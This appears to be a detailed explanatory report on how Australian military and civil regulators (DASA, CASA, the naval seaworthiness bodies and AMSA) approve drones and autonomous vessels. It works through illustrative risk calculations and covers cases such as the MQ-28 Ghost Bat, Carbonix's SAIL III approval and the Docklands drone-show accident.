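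DASA issues the permit if the controls eliminate or minimise the risks SFARP. The permit identifies the aircraft, the operator, the main controls and the occurrences the operator must report. DASA may also require formal airworthiness arrangements, only where they tangibly improve safety. It might not require them for a few flights that pass people only briefly.

### One aircraft over a range, a town and a city

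One example is an unarmed surveillance aircraft that weighs 120 kg and has a 6-metre wingspan and a top speed of 100 knots (185 km/h). Its design is established, and a pilot can override its automatic navigation.

**Over a Defence range**, the unit can use the scenario for controlled ground and needs no approval from DASA. Each aircraft must have its own pilot and fly either in airspace that excludes outside traffic or below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace with precautions for civil aircraft.

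The unit draws a green area for normal flight, an orange area for brief corrections and a red area that allows for an emergency landing or crash. An "adjacent area" lies beyond these in case every attempt to contain the aircraft fails. Its width is the distance the aircraft can fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For an aircraft flying at 100 knots, the width is 9.3 km.

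DASA limits the average population density of the adjacent area, so an area that contains a town can still meet the limit. If the range operation occupies a 10 km by 10 km square, a strip 9.3 km wide around it covers about 640 square kilometres. A town of 6,000 people in that strip adds only about 9 people per square kilometre to the average. The unit should therefore locate any such town and keep away from it, as DASA's guidance on identified populations also recommends.

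**Near a town**, the unit would need a permit. The aircraft is too big for the 1-metre scenario. An Approved UAS Organisation could use the 8-metre scenario if the airspace excluded outside traffic, but the airspace around most towns is open to civil aircraft.

The sum for expected deaths per flight hour is the same as for the riverbank drone, with an added factor for shelter: failure rate × lethal area × population density × share of people unsheltered. With purely illustrative figures of one crash in 10,000 hours, a lethal area of 10 square metres, 500 people per square kilometre and half of them outdoors, this gives

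10⁻⁴ × 10 × (500 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one death in four million flight hours. The figure assumes that every crash occurs in the town. If the aircraft stays to one side and only one crash in ten would reach the town, the result falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The lethal area is easy to underestimate. A 6-metre wing that stays below head height for the last 10 metres of a shallow glide sweeps 60 square metres, which makes the expected toll six times higher. A 120 kg aircraft might also break through a light roof, so some people indoors might not be sheltered. DASA warns that census data may be out of date and miss seasonal changes in population.

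The result is a collective risk, the expected number of deaths across the whole town. If the town covers 10 square kilometres and the aircraft could come down anywhere in it, the individual risk to someone standing outside is about a one in ten billion chance of death per flight hour. Under the October 2025 guidance, DASA expected applicants to check both kinds of risk against agreed targets if a large aircraft would loiter near a dense population.

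The SFARP duty means good figures would not be enough to get the permit if the unit could reasonably photograph the same place from farther away or fly when fewer people were outside. Similarly, under the old guidance on mid-air collisions, a model that showed "low" risk would not normally justify leaving out stronger controls.

CASA, the civil aviation regulator, judges these risks with its own method, AusSORA. Civil operators have applied for complex flights under AusSORA since 11 May 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *Australia introduces AusSORA for complex drone operations* describes the method as an adaptation of an international framework.

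**Over a city**, with 5,000 people per square kilometre and the other figures unchanged, expected deaths rise to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one death in 400,000 hours. To match the town's figure, the aircraft would have to crash only once in 100,000 hours. Certification exists mainly because an operator who cannot keep the aircraft away from people has to make it more reliable.

A permit for flight over a city is possible but harder to justify. DASA previously expected "an overriding and substantial capability imperative" for flying an uncertified aircraft over the public. The new permit rules do not repeat that test and allow flight over people if the applicant shows that it has eliminated or minimised the risks SFARP. This may make such permits easier to obtain.

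For regular flights, the unit would probably need the Certified category, which the 2026 rewrite left largely unchanged. The design needs a Military Type Certificate, DASA's formal finding that it meets the agreed airworthiness requirements. The operator needs a Military Air Operator Certificate and must comply with the maintenance regulations and the rules of the air. The pilot must be a qualified military pilot or meet requirements that the operator sets.

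### What the recognised design code leaves out

An airworthiness code is a set of design requirements for things like structural strength and flight control reliability. For certified fixed-wing drones, DASA recognises Edition 3 of STANAG 4671, a NATO standard, provided the applicant meets DASA's additional requirements. NATO wrote the standard for aircraft of 150 kg or more, so the builder of the 120 kg aircraft would first have to agree with DASA on how to apply it.

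STANAG 4671 derives from European rules for small crewed aeroplanes. *Certified Category UAS*, a chapter of DASA's design requirements manual, describes these origins as sound, but notes that around 2021 designers and military regulators had not yet used the standard much and it lacked a proven safety record. DASA therefore tells project teams to keep looking, throughout the aircraft's life, for signs that the standard's assumptions are wrong.

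The code also has large exclusions. They include:

- sensing and avoiding other aircraft
- releasing weapons or other stores
- cyber security
- engines, propellers and lithium batteries
- supersonic flight
- "non-deterministic flight".

DASA fills many of these gaps with requirements from its rules for crewed aircraft, including those on cyber security. It has not prescribed a design standard for detect-and-avoid equipment. If an aircraft needs such equipment to enter an airspace, the applicant must identify suitable requirements and propose them to DASA for approval. The applicant has to do the same for non-deterministic flight.

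The code defines non-deterministic flight as flight in which nobody has determined the flight profile in advance, or in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. Flight can meet this definition even when the software involves no randomness. A trained neural network may always give the same output for the same image and still surprise the crew, because nobody can work out in advance how it will respond to a new scene.

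The boundary of this exclusion is unclear. The crew can predict what the surveillance aircraft will do if it follows a stored route and returns home when its fuel runs low, but often cannot if it chooses its own search pattern according to what its camera detects. An aircraft that steers around storms by published rules falls between these cases, because the crew know the rules but not the route. A project team would benefit from settling with DASA whether the exclusion applies before it fixes the design.

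Because applicants propose the requirements, DASA can consider new technology without waiting for NATO to revise its standard, but two builders might end up with quite different requirements for similar aircraft. DASA also warns that some designs may be too novel for the code to be a sufficient basis for safety. Techniques that help show such designs are safe, including runtime monitors that take over when behaviour becomes unsafe, are part of the wider problem of assuring learned components.

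Guidance for the Specific category is also incomplete. DASA's *Specific Category UAS*, another chapter of the design manual, was supposed to explain how much confidence to place in common technical controls, but in December 2025 its main section was still a placeholder with an instruction to contact the chapter's sponsor. DASA's *Release of DASR Amendment* (2026) announced new guidance on uncrewed aircraft in a different manual but no replacement for this section.

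The missing guidance matters to anyone applying for a permit. The surveillance aircraft might have a geofence, which is software that keeps it inside a mapped boundary. A geofence that works 99 times in 100 would greatly reduce the risk to a nearby town. But if it relies on the same satellite receiver as the navigation system, a single fault could both make the aircraft stray and disable the geofence. Under the 2026 rules, units have to consider such failures, but the rules include no scale for how much credit a particular design deserves for reducing risk.

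### What the pilot must be able to do

Pilots in the Open category and in most of the standard scenarios must be able to intervene at every stage of flight, except when the control link is lost. DASA defines intervention as an action, command or input that dictates what the aircraft does in flight. In the standard scenarios, the pilot should be able to change the flight path and take any other suitable safety action.

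These rules allow a good deal of autonomy. The aircraft can choose its route, avoid obstacles and land itself without the pilot approving each decision, as long as the pilot can override it. The pilot must also notice any problem in time to do so. At 100 knots, the surveillance aircraft travels about 200 metres during a one-second link delay and the pilot's three-second reaction time. DASA tells units to allow for both delays when they draw the orange and red areas.

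The exception for lost links is important because the aircraft has to act when nobody can correct it. DASA expects units to plan safe routes and heights for this, and to agree them with air traffic control where necessary. Testers can check a fixed route home beforehand, but if a learned component chooses the route, the unit needs evidence about how it chooses. Armed aircraft have a second exception during "terminal guidance", the final approach to the target, so this rule does not guarantee that a person can stop every attack at the last moment.

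An Approved UAS Organisation may let one pilot fly many small aircraft at once, each no larger than 1 metre and no faster than 50 knots. The aircraft must stay either over ground or water that Defence controls, in airspace that excludes outside traffic, or, with precautions, over international waters. The unit should brief and authorise the aircraft as a single flight, and must assess whether the displays and controls require more attention than the pilot can give.

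DASA sets no maximum number of aircraft, so the limit has to come from that assessment. If each of ten aircraft independently needs the pilot's attention 5 per cent of the time, two or more will need it at once for about 9 per cent of the flight. With twenty aircraft, the figure is about 26 per cent. Problems may coincide more often in practice, because a gust front or radio interference can affect the whole group. A pilot who can intervene in every aircraft may still be unable to handle two emergencies at once.

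The scenario for test and high-speed flights also allows one pilot to operate several aircraft of any size. Its conditions rely on keeping people and critical infrastructure out of the area and on containing the aircraft, unless a flight-test safety delegate approves otherwise. They do not repeat the requirement that the pilot be able to intervene.

Under an operating permit, a "DASA approved system" can control an aircraft even if no pilot can intervene. DASA included this option to allow for autonomous aircraft and AI. The applicant should define how much control the system has, identify and analyse the functions and failures affected by removing the pilot, and justify how it manages the risks.

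A pilot's job includes noticing smoke on a camera image, questioning an odd position reading and deciding that a field is too crowded for a landing. The analysis should show which equipment will do each of these tasks, or why the flight is safe if nothing does. DASA has not published a minimum standard for the system that replaces the pilot, so these cases will depend heavily on its staff's judgement.

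### The MQ-28 Ghost Bat

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that Boeing developed in Australia with the Air Force. It is meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft and carries out parts of its mission autonomously. It first flew in February 2021 at Woomera, a very large, sparsely populated test range in South Australia. In December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone there with an air-to-air missile.

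The MQ-28 has an independent flight termination system, which can end a flight if the normal controls fail. Under DASA's 2026 guidance for high-speed aircraft, such a system should have its own power source, antenna and control actuators, so that a fault elsewhere cannot disable it. It should also give the pilot a separate indication of the aircraft's position and height, and activate automatically when the aircraft's position or actions are in doubt. The MQ-28 was flying years before this guidance appeared, and the public record does not show whether its system has all of these features.

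Defence does not appear to have published the MQ-28's operating permit or any other approval document, so the category, the flight limits and the conditions for the missile firing are not public. The aircraft's crash rate, the reliability of its termination system and the evidence that DASA accepted for its autonomous functions are not public either. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit details of a system that brings the aircraft down. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how DASA dealt with non-deterministic flight, or whether the aircraft's permitted behaviour was predictable enough that the question did not arise.

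The flights at Woomera also provide only limited evidence about flying elsewhere. Over empty desert, a termination system can deal with a malfunction by crashing the aircraft, but a crash in a town might kill people, and an aircraft falling out of formation could endanger a crewed jet. To operate the MQ-28 routinely beyond the range, Defence would need evidence that the aircraft can keep flying safely after a fault, or reach a place where it can come down without hurting anyone.

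## How do civil drone rules judge the same risks?

The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) regulates civil drones under Part 101 of the Civil Aviation Safety Regulations 1998. As in Defence, someone flying a small drone low and within sight needs little or no approval, and the requirements increase with the size of the aircraft and the number of people below. For complex flights, unlike Defence, CASA starts from a fixed target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and publishes tables that set requirements according to the aircraft's size and the population beneath it.

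### Who needs CASA's permission

The lightest rules apply to the "excluded category". A business can fly a drone weighing less than 2 kg without an operator's certificate or a licensed pilot if it registers the drone, the pilot has a basic accreditation and the flight meets standard conditions. These include flying by day, within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and at least 30 metres from other people. Landowners can fly heavier drones over their own land. In its 2025 rewrite, DASA set out to realign the military Open category with CASA's rules, so the limits for small drones are now similar.

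Most other commercial operators need a remotely piloted aircraft operator's certificate, and their pilots need licences. The certificate holder works from an operations manual that CASA has approved, and a chief remote pilot is responsible for training and compliance. Some flights need further approval, including those where one pilot controls several drones and those beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot cannot see the aircraft.

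Autonomy Global's *Australian BVLOS Operations A-Z*, a trade guide, puts the fee for a basic beyond-line-of-sight application at about $2,880 and the assessment at four to six months. Near the end of the assessment, a CASA inspector watches a flight with simulated emergencies. CASA is also trialling "broad area" approvals for drones up to 3 metres across, which let certificate holders decide for themselves whether a site meets published criteria. DJI (2026), which sells drones for this work, reports that approvals now often take days or weeks, down from six to twelve months.

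### Working out the risk with SORA

CASA's default method for assessing complex drone flights is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. CASA's *AusSORA* (2026) adapts SORA version 2.5 to Australia and governs all new applications. CASA is finishing applications made before 11 May under the earlier rules, and existing approvals move to AusSORA at renewal. AusSORA's air-risk steps still use annexes that JARUS wrote for version 2.0.

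Suppose a civil operator wants to fly the 120 kg surveillance aircraft over farmland beside the town, at 600 metres and out of the pilot's sight. The aircraft has a 6-metre wingspan and a top speed of 100 knots (51 metres per second). The operator first maps the flight area, a margin for corrections and a "ground risk buffer" where the aircraft could come down. The simplest rule makes the buffer at least as wide as the aircraft's flying height, which is 600 metres here.

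The operator then looks up the **ground risk class**. This aircraft falls in the column for wingspans up to 8 metres and speeds up to 75 metres per second (about 145 knots), the same limits DASA uses for its larger standard scenarios. The row depends on the most densely populated part of the mapped area.

| Area below | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | Assurance level, low air risk | Assurance level, medium air risk |
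|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | Participants only | 2 | II | IV |
| Scarcely populated | Under 5 | 4 | III | IV |
| Lightly populated | Under 50 | 5 | IV | IV |
| Sparsely populated | Under 500 | 6 | V | V |
| Suburban | Under 5,000 | 7 | VI | VI |
| High-density city | Under 50,000 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

Farmland with 20 people per square kilometre gives class 5. The town has 500, which is exactly on the boundary between two density bands. Where the figures and CASA's written descriptions disagree, CASA generally follows the descriptions, under which a town of family homes on small blocks counts as suburban.

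Mitigations can lower the class. An operator who reduces the number of people exposed by about 90 per cent, for example by flying when a worksite is empty, can subtract one point. A 99 per cent reduction subtracts two points, and a 99.9 per cent reduction subtracts three. Softening the impact, usually with a parachute, subtracts one or two. In June 2026, the only drones CASA listed as assessed for this were DJI models with parachutes.

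The evidence required depends on the size of the reduction claimed. An operator can declare a one-point reduction for exposing fewer people without providing evidence, unless the claim relies on shelter and the aircraft weighs over 25 kg. Such evidence would be hard to provide here because the 120 kg aircraft has about 159,000 joules of energy at full speed, about 40 times as much as the 4 kg survey drone falling from 100 metres. The class for the farmland flight therefore probably stays at 5.

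The **air risk class** rates the chance of meeting another aircraft, from "a" (very unlikely) to "d". Under JARUS's guidelines, a flight at 600 metres in uncontrolled airspace starts at "c" (medium). According to CASA's *About our assessment framework*, an operator may be able to lower the class by flying at night, when fewer light aircraft are about, or by agreeing on restrictions with local airspace users. The operator also needs a way to avoid any remaining traffic.

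Finally, a table in the main volume of JARUS's guidelines combines the two classes into a **specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL)**, from I to VI. The farmland flight is SAIL IV. A flight over the town would be SAIL VI, and one over a city centre would fall outside SORA and need a certified aircraft, much as under the military rules.

### Why the town gets such a strict result

CASA's *Guidance for compliance with airworthiness operational safety objectives* (2026), a draft annex to the AusSORA circular, gives the failure rates behind these levels. At SAIL IV, CASA allows the operator to lose control of the aircraft once in 10,000 hours and assumes that one loss in a hundred kills someone. At SAIL VI, it assumes that every loss kills someone, so it allows only one in a million hours.

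The illustrative figures for the military permit were far more forgiving. They gave 0.0025 deaths per crash in the town, so one crash in 2,500 hours would have met the same target. The two results differ by a factor of 400:

- AusSORA puts the town in a band that runs up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, ten times its actual density.
- AusSORA gives no credit for shelter unless the operator claims it, which doubles the number of people exposed.
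- One death per crash at the top of that band implies a lethal area of about 200 square metres, 20 times the figure used for the permit.

Some of this caution comes from using one column for every aircraft up to 8 metres in size and 75 metres per second in speed. An operator can submit evidence that its aircraft has a smaller lethal area, but CASA recommends a meeting before the operator applies. The tables are quick to use and hard to manipulate, but they can overstate the risk from a particular aircraft. A calculation for that aircraft can be more accurate, provided someone competent checks the lethal area and the crash rate.

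### What the operator has to prove

The SAIL determines how strictly CASA applies 17 operational safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and radio links. For each objective, CASA sets a level of "robustness", which combines how good a precaution must be with how well the applicant must prove it. Broadly, the applicant declares compliance at low robustness and provides supporting evidence at medium, while at high robustness CASA or another competent body validates the claim.

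At SAIL I and II, CASA relies on the operator's organisation, procedures and pilots, and generally does not assess the aircraft's design or reliability. At SAIL IV, three objectives require high robustness: the operator's competence, its procedures and the outside services it depends on. Thirteen require medium robustness. Only the objective that the essential parts of the aircraft meet an airworthiness design standard requires low robustness.

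Even for that one, the draft requires the aircraft to complete a programme of flight tests, agreed with CASA, without any failure that could cause a loss of control or an unplanned landing. The designer must also analyse how each function could fail. At SAIL IV, each type of catastrophic failure must occur less than once in 100,000 hours, because CASA assumes that an aircraft has about ten such types and that together they must occur no more than once in 10,000 hours.

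Eleven organisations and individuals commented on the draft, and most supported it, according to CASA's *Guidance on airworthiness related operational safety objectives* (2026). Some feared that SAIL III and IV would become like traditional certification. Others pointed out that an operator who buys a drone off the shelf may not be able to get the manufacturer's design data. CASA replied on 30 June that it would go ahead with refinements and did not intend to match the rigour of certification at SAIL IV or below.

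### If the aircraft escapes

CASA also considers what happens if the aircraft flies beyond the buffer, as SORA assumes it will in one out of ten losses of control. DASA averages the population over a strip around the flight area, while CASA draws a circle around the launch point, with the aircraft's maximum range as its radius, and gives more weight to people near the centre. CASA's officers do this calculation themselves and tell the applicant if the aircraft needs stronger containment.

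The published method contains an inconsistency that could change the result. In the text, the weighting follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the aircraft's range, but the formula uses half the range as the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. For an aircraft with a range of 100 km, the standard deviation is 50 km according to the text and about 7 km according to the formula, if the officer works in kilometres.

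Suppose that 5,000 people live beside the launch point and nobody else lives within range. The weighted density is about 0.4 people per square kilometre by the circular's text and about 16 by its formula, a difference of two ground risk classes. CASA's software may well calculate the density correctly, but an operator who tries to reproduce the result from the circular could get a very different one.

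### Carbonix's SAIL III approval

In July 2026, the Sydney company Carbonix announced that its long-range fixed-wing drone had achieved "Safety Assurance Integrity Level (SAIL) III certification", which it believes is a world first for this class of aircraft. Australian Defence Magazine's *Carbonix achieves SAIL III drone certification* (2026) reports that the company had to demonstrate the reliability of the drone's structure, propulsion, avionics and communications, and of its manufacturing, supply chain and maintenance. *Carbonix wins drone certification for Surat Basin ops* (Tarre, 2026) adds software to the list and names CASA as the certifying body. CASA does not appear to have published a statement about the approval or the evidence for it.

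CASA's documents expand SAIL differently, as "specific assurance and integrity level", and apply it to an operation, so the same drone could fly at SAIL II over a desert and need SAIL IV beside a town. The approval also requires less than normal aviation certification. Under the draft guidance, a SAIL III aircraft does not have to meet an airworthiness design standard, and its software does not need a formal development assurance level. The expected rate of losing control is one in 1,000 hours, so a fleet flying 5,000 hours a year could lose control five times in that year and still be within the expected rate.

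The approval most likely means that CASA has accepted the company's technical evidence for operations up to SAIL III, so Carbonix should not have to prove the same things again for each new site. CASA has since allowed Carbonix to fly beyond line of sight across the Surat Basin in southern Queensland, an area about the size of Belgium, to inspect gas wells and pipelines. Helicopters and light aircraft have traditionally done much of this work. But the approval would not cover the 120 kg aircraft's flight beside the town, or a similar flight by any other aircraft, because such flights need SAIL IV.

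### The Docklands drone show

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne. Within minutes, 427 of them were in the water, and divers later recovered 236. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates civil transport accidents, found that the wind was too strong for the drones.

The drones' manufacturer set a wind limit of 8 metres per second. According to ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the crew measured 7 on the ground 13 minutes before launch, and the pilot in command knew that the wind would probably be stronger higher up. Within 20 seconds of the launch command, the swarm was in wind of 9.9 metres per second, which rose to 18.5 on the way to the show area. The motors could not hold the drones in position even at full power. Drones collided,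 at least 11 crossed the geofence, and most of the rest sank into the harbour while responding to the pilot's command to hover.

The control software showed the wind speed in a corner of the screen the whole time. An update had added this display a few months earlier, but neither pilot knew about it, and it had no alarm. The operator's wind plan included the option of testing conditions with a single drone, but the operator had not added this to its normal procedures.

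The pilot in command was also overloaded. The client and senior managers wanted the show to go ahead, and the port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes. A boat's mast was in the way, so the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the flight paths with help over the phone. The copilot was out of practice but outranked the pilot as the company's chief remote pilot, and repeatedly said that conditions were suitable.

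The drones were following their programmed routes in conditions they could not handle. As with the survey drone and the sunbathers, the accident did not start with a broken part. The wind had passed the limit about half a minute before the swarm left the launch area, so a runtime monitor could have stopped the drones from leaving. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer at least add an alarm.

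The approval process had left most of this to the operator. In May 2023, CASA gave the company a 12-month approval to fly shows anywhere in Australia, subject to conditions. CASA had approved the company's manuals and checked the pilots it authorised to fly swarms, but the company assessed each site itself. Its manuals did not require another proficiency check after a major software change, and neither CASA nor the company required training in how two pilots should work together.

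The exclusion zone was also inadequate, although this did not cause the accident. The company's manual required about 70 metres between the geofence and the public at the maximum permitted height, but the distance at Docklands was 47 to 54 metres. Even 70 metres would not have been enough, because the company's calculation assumed that the wind would stay within the drones' limit. The ATSB calculated that wind at twice the limit required more than 100 metres. The zone was therefore least reliable in wind above the limit, when the drones were most likely to stray.

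On 25 May 2026, another show lost 89 drones at Sydney Harbour. A witness said drones fell within metres of people, according to Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*. The Vivid Sydney festival cancelled the rest of its drone shows. The ATSB is investigating and has not yet published a cause.

### Civil and military rules compared

In Defence, the service chief or group head is accountable for the risk to bystanders, and DASA decides whether a permit is justified. A civil operator is responsible for its own flights, and CASA decides on the public's behalf whether they meet the target. CASA is more independent because it does not answer to anyone who wants the drone in service, whereas DASA works under the Chief of Air Force. Civil operators also have the SFARP duty, so meeting CASA's target is not enough by itself.

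Both regulators leave many lower-risk flights to the operator's own assessment. DASA does this through standard scenarios, and CASA through declarations and broad-area approvals. This is reasonable where few people are exposed, but less so at Docklands, which is in the middle of a city. The civil system has an advantage after an accident, because the ATSB is separate from both the operator and CASA and publishes its findings. Defence normally investigates its own aircraft accidents.

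CASA also publishes more of its reasoning, including target failure rates and the comments of respondents who agreed to publication. DASA's rules and much of its guidance are public too, but contain fewer numbers. The two regulators differ little in how open they are about individual approvals, since outsiders cannot see the evidence for either Carbonix's drone or the MQ-28.

The civil rules are weakest on software that makes its own decisions, which none of the 17 objectives specifically addresses. The closest is the objective on system safety, but the draft guidance limits it to technical failures and treats pilot error as a separate, operational matter. If a drone lands on sunbathers because its software misread an image, the accident fits neither category well. A designer could list the landing as "unintended behaviour", which the draft includes among the failures to consider, but would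 then have to show how rarely a machine-learning component makes that mistake.

The military code STANAG 4671 excludes flight that the crew cannot predict. CASA lists it as potentially suitable for civil drones but does not mention that exclusion. DASA's permits provide for aircraft that no pilot can override, whereas several of CASA's objectives assume a remote crew who are trained, fit and able to take control in an emergency. The operator of a drone without such a crew would first have to agree with CASA on what should replace the crew.

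## How are autonomous ships and undersea vehicles approved?

An uncrewed Defence vessel needs separate approvals for its design and operation, as a crewed warship does. Civil operators need similar approvals from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), usually with exemptions because the civil rules assume people are on board. Neither system appears to have a fixed target like CASA's limit of one death per million flight hours, so approval depends more on how officials judge the evidence.

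### The Defence seaworthiness system

The Chief of Navy, as Defence Seaworthiness Authority, appoints three bodies, which together assure that naval vessels are "safe to operate, and operated safely", in the words of the Australian Department of Defence.

| Body | What it decides | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Naval Classification Authority | Whether the vessel is safe to operate | Proof that design, construction and maintenance meet the agreed rules |
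| Australian Naval Seaworthiness Authority | Whether the operator can run it safely | Operating limits, competent people and management systems |
| Australian Naval Flag Administrator | Whether it belongs on the naval register | Proof of classification and authority to operate |

Approval of the seven-metre minehunting boat would start with an "Operating and Support Intent", in which its owner, usually a three-star officer, defines what the boat is for. The Classification Authority uses this document to decide which rules apply, and can issue a certificate once the evidence shows that the boat meets them. The boat's operator, usually a one-star officer, needs a separate certificate from the Seaworthiness Authority.

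The role of a fourth body, the Naval Materiel Seaworthiness Assurance Agency, is less clear. The agency sent staff to a course on autonomous vessels in 2024 (Australian Department of Defence, 2024), but the department's 2025 guide to the seaworthiness system does not mention the agency. The guide makes the Classification Authority responsible for checking equipment, so a project team should ask early who will review its engineering evidence.

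The certificate rules have two exceptions. A naval permit lets a vessel operate under defined conditions without a certificate, or outside the terms of its existing one, which would suit a prototype. A "command clearance" covers urgent or compelling operations when there is no time to seek a permit. In both cases, the Australian Department of Defence applies the SFARP test to the added risk. A commander could therefore send the minehunting boat into a crowded port at short notice, but would have to consider the risk to ferries there.

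### Classification rules for vessels without crews

The Classification Authority has a separate division of rules for remote and autonomous vessels. The Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) grades them from 0 to 4 on each of three scales: how much an operator can monitor, how much the operator can control, and how much the vessel does by itself. The autonomy scale runs as follows:

| Level | What the vessel does | What the operator does |
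|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides warnings or advice at most | Navigates |
| A1 | Follows set waypoints | Handles everything else |
| A2 | Navigates and avoids collisions | Responds if the vessel fails or asks for help |
| A3 | Pursues a goal | Monitors, often several systems at once |
| A4 | Completes the goal in all conditions | Starts the mission |

Separate scales are useful because autonomy and supervision can vary independently. A disposable underwater vehicle might score 4 for autonomy and 0 for monitoring, while a surface boat with the same autonomy could send live video to an operator who can take over. However, the levels describe only which functions a vessel has, so a boat that avoids collisions badly could still count as A2.

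The Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) requires "safe, predictable and reliable decision-making" from control software, and a record of each decision with an explanation in plain English. Before a mission starts, the software must show commanders what it might do. The manufacturer must have a process for updating the software and returning to an earlier version, and there must be a way to verify and validate performance throughout the vessel's life.

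Software that follows written rules can easily produce the explanation, for example "turned right because a ferry was approaching from the right". A neural network's decision is harder to explain because a second program may have to write the explanation, which may not reflect what caused the turn. The chapter does not specify how a builder should check that the explanation is accurate, or how often a decision may be wrong.

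Large surface vessels (24 metres or more) have their own detailed rules. The Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) requires their essential safety functions to survive at least one fault or operator error. These functions must also keep working however heavily the combat systems use the sensors and processors, so a vessel tracking a target must keep looking for fishing boats.

Most of Australia's autonomous vessels are much smaller. In June 2024, the Australian Department of Defence's *Division 5* listed the sections on small surface vessels and autonomous underwater vehicles as "in development", along with the solutions and guidance that should accompany every chapter. Based on that list, the minehunting boat's builder would have general goals to meet but no standard solutions to choose from, and would have to persuade the authority that its own solutions were adequate.

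### The gaps found in 2024 and what has changed

Horne and colleagues, who worked for the Defence seaworthiness regulator, examined the previous system in 2024. That system required the officer responsible for a capability to have a "seaworthiness case", which included a safety and environment case. They concluded that this could work for autonomous vessels if the regulator provided good guidance and stayed in close contact with operators. They were assessing their own office's system but were frank about its problems.

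The existing rules assumed a crew and a working life of ten years or more. A small boat that its developers rebuild every few months could face surveys and costs out of proportion to its risks. Technical standards written for such vessels were also lacking. Uncrewed vessels also posed hazards that a crew would normally deal with, such as a leak or a lost vehicle that stays on the seabed with its batteries.

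Defence has since replaced the framework with a system that dates from October 2025. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Naval Seaworthiness Regulation* page, dated January 2026, the new regulations include one specifically on autonomous vessel operations. Like the classification rules, the regulations set goals and allow alternative ways of meeting them. Regulators have also gained some practical experience. In 2024, 22 staff from Defence, AMSA and other regulators took a three-day course that ended with them operating autonomous vessels on a lake in Canberra.

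These changes address the assumption about crews better than they address the lack of standards. Defence also can't decide alone whether a vessel with nobody on board is legally a warship.

### Which civil laws exclude Defence vessels?

The federal law for domestic commercial vessels, the *Marine Safety (Domestic Commercial Vessel) National Law Act 2012*, does not apply to a "defence vessel". The federal *Navigation Act 2012*, which mainly covers large ships on overseas voyages, does not apply to "naval vessels".

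The first Act defines defence vessels to include a warship or other military vessel that is under the command of a member of the armed forces, carries marks of nationality and is "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". An uncrewed boat may not meet the last condition. Horne and colleagues report that legal scholars generally think such vessels can qualify, and that some consider a vessel to be under command if it carries out its commander's intent. No court had decided the point, and AMSA has no power to decide it. The Act also excludes government vessels used only as naval auxiliaries on non-commercial service, and the minehunting boat may qualify for that exclusion more easily.

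A builder may need AMSA's approval for sea trials held before the Navy takes over the vessel. Even an excluded vessel must comply with workplace safety law, port requirements and any applicable state rules.

Some autonomous craft may not legally be "ships". Under ship registration law, this depends on whether a craft can navigate the high seas. The maritime lawyers' association MLAANZ suggests that, for a fully autonomous craft, that would depend on how sophisticated its software is. This would have the odd effect of bringing craft with better software under more law.

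### The civil approval process

A domestic commercial vessel normally needs a certificate of survey for its construction, a certificate of operation and a qualified master and crew. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) can exempt a vessel from particular requirements and attach conditions. Operators of autonomous vessels under 12 metres have to apply for a specific exemption from survey. AMSA bases its guidance on the exemptions it gives to small conventional vessels, but it can still refuse one.

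A builder can support an application by using the *Australian Code of Practice* for autonomous and remotely operated vessels, which the Defence research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems published in April 2022. The code covers design, construction, survey and operation. It is voluntary, so following it does not guarantee an exemption, but it gives the builder and AMSA a common starting point. Stotz's *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS)* describes a project that used guidance from both AMSA and the centre in this way.

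In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) for large commercial ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international safety convention, and the master remains responsible for the ship even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

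IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and proposed 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. The committee wants evidence from ships in service first, but it ran out of time in May to decide how to collect that evidence and postponed that decision to its December session.

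The code will have little direct effect on the vessels Defence is buying. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes from a late draft that it does not cover warships. Most small survey boats also fall outside SOLAS. Friedman also found a tension in the draft that matters more widely. The draft defined autonomous functions as ones that work without human intervention, but also required human oversight and control. A regulator could take this to require an operator who can step in or one who supervises constantly, and constant supervision would remove much of the benefit of autonomy.

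### Why the collision regulations are hard to test

Vessels avoid each other by following the international collision regulations (COLREGs). Every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by other available means. Its crew must also take the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" and act with "good seamanship". The rules don't define terms like "safe distance" and "risk of collision" numerically. According to Marine Link, this is a problem for programmers, who need values an algorithm can use.

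Suppose testers require the minehunting boat to pass at least 200 metres from any other vessel. In the open sea, that is uncomfortably close to a tanker, but in a channel 150 metres wide, the boat could not pass any vessel. Distance is also only part of good seamanship. If the boat keeps its distance through a series of small turns, the other crew may not be able to tell what it is doing, and the regulations call for changes of course large enough to notice.

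Deciding when to act is even harder. When two powered vessels cross, the one that sees the other on its right must give way, while the other holds its course and speed. The second vessel may act once it is apparent that the first is not giving way, and must act once the first can no longer avoid a collision alone. Two vessels approaching at a combined 30 knots close a gap of one nautical mile in two minutes. If the boat's software acts too early, it may turn the boat into the path of a ferry that was about to give way, and if it acts too late, the two vessels will collide.

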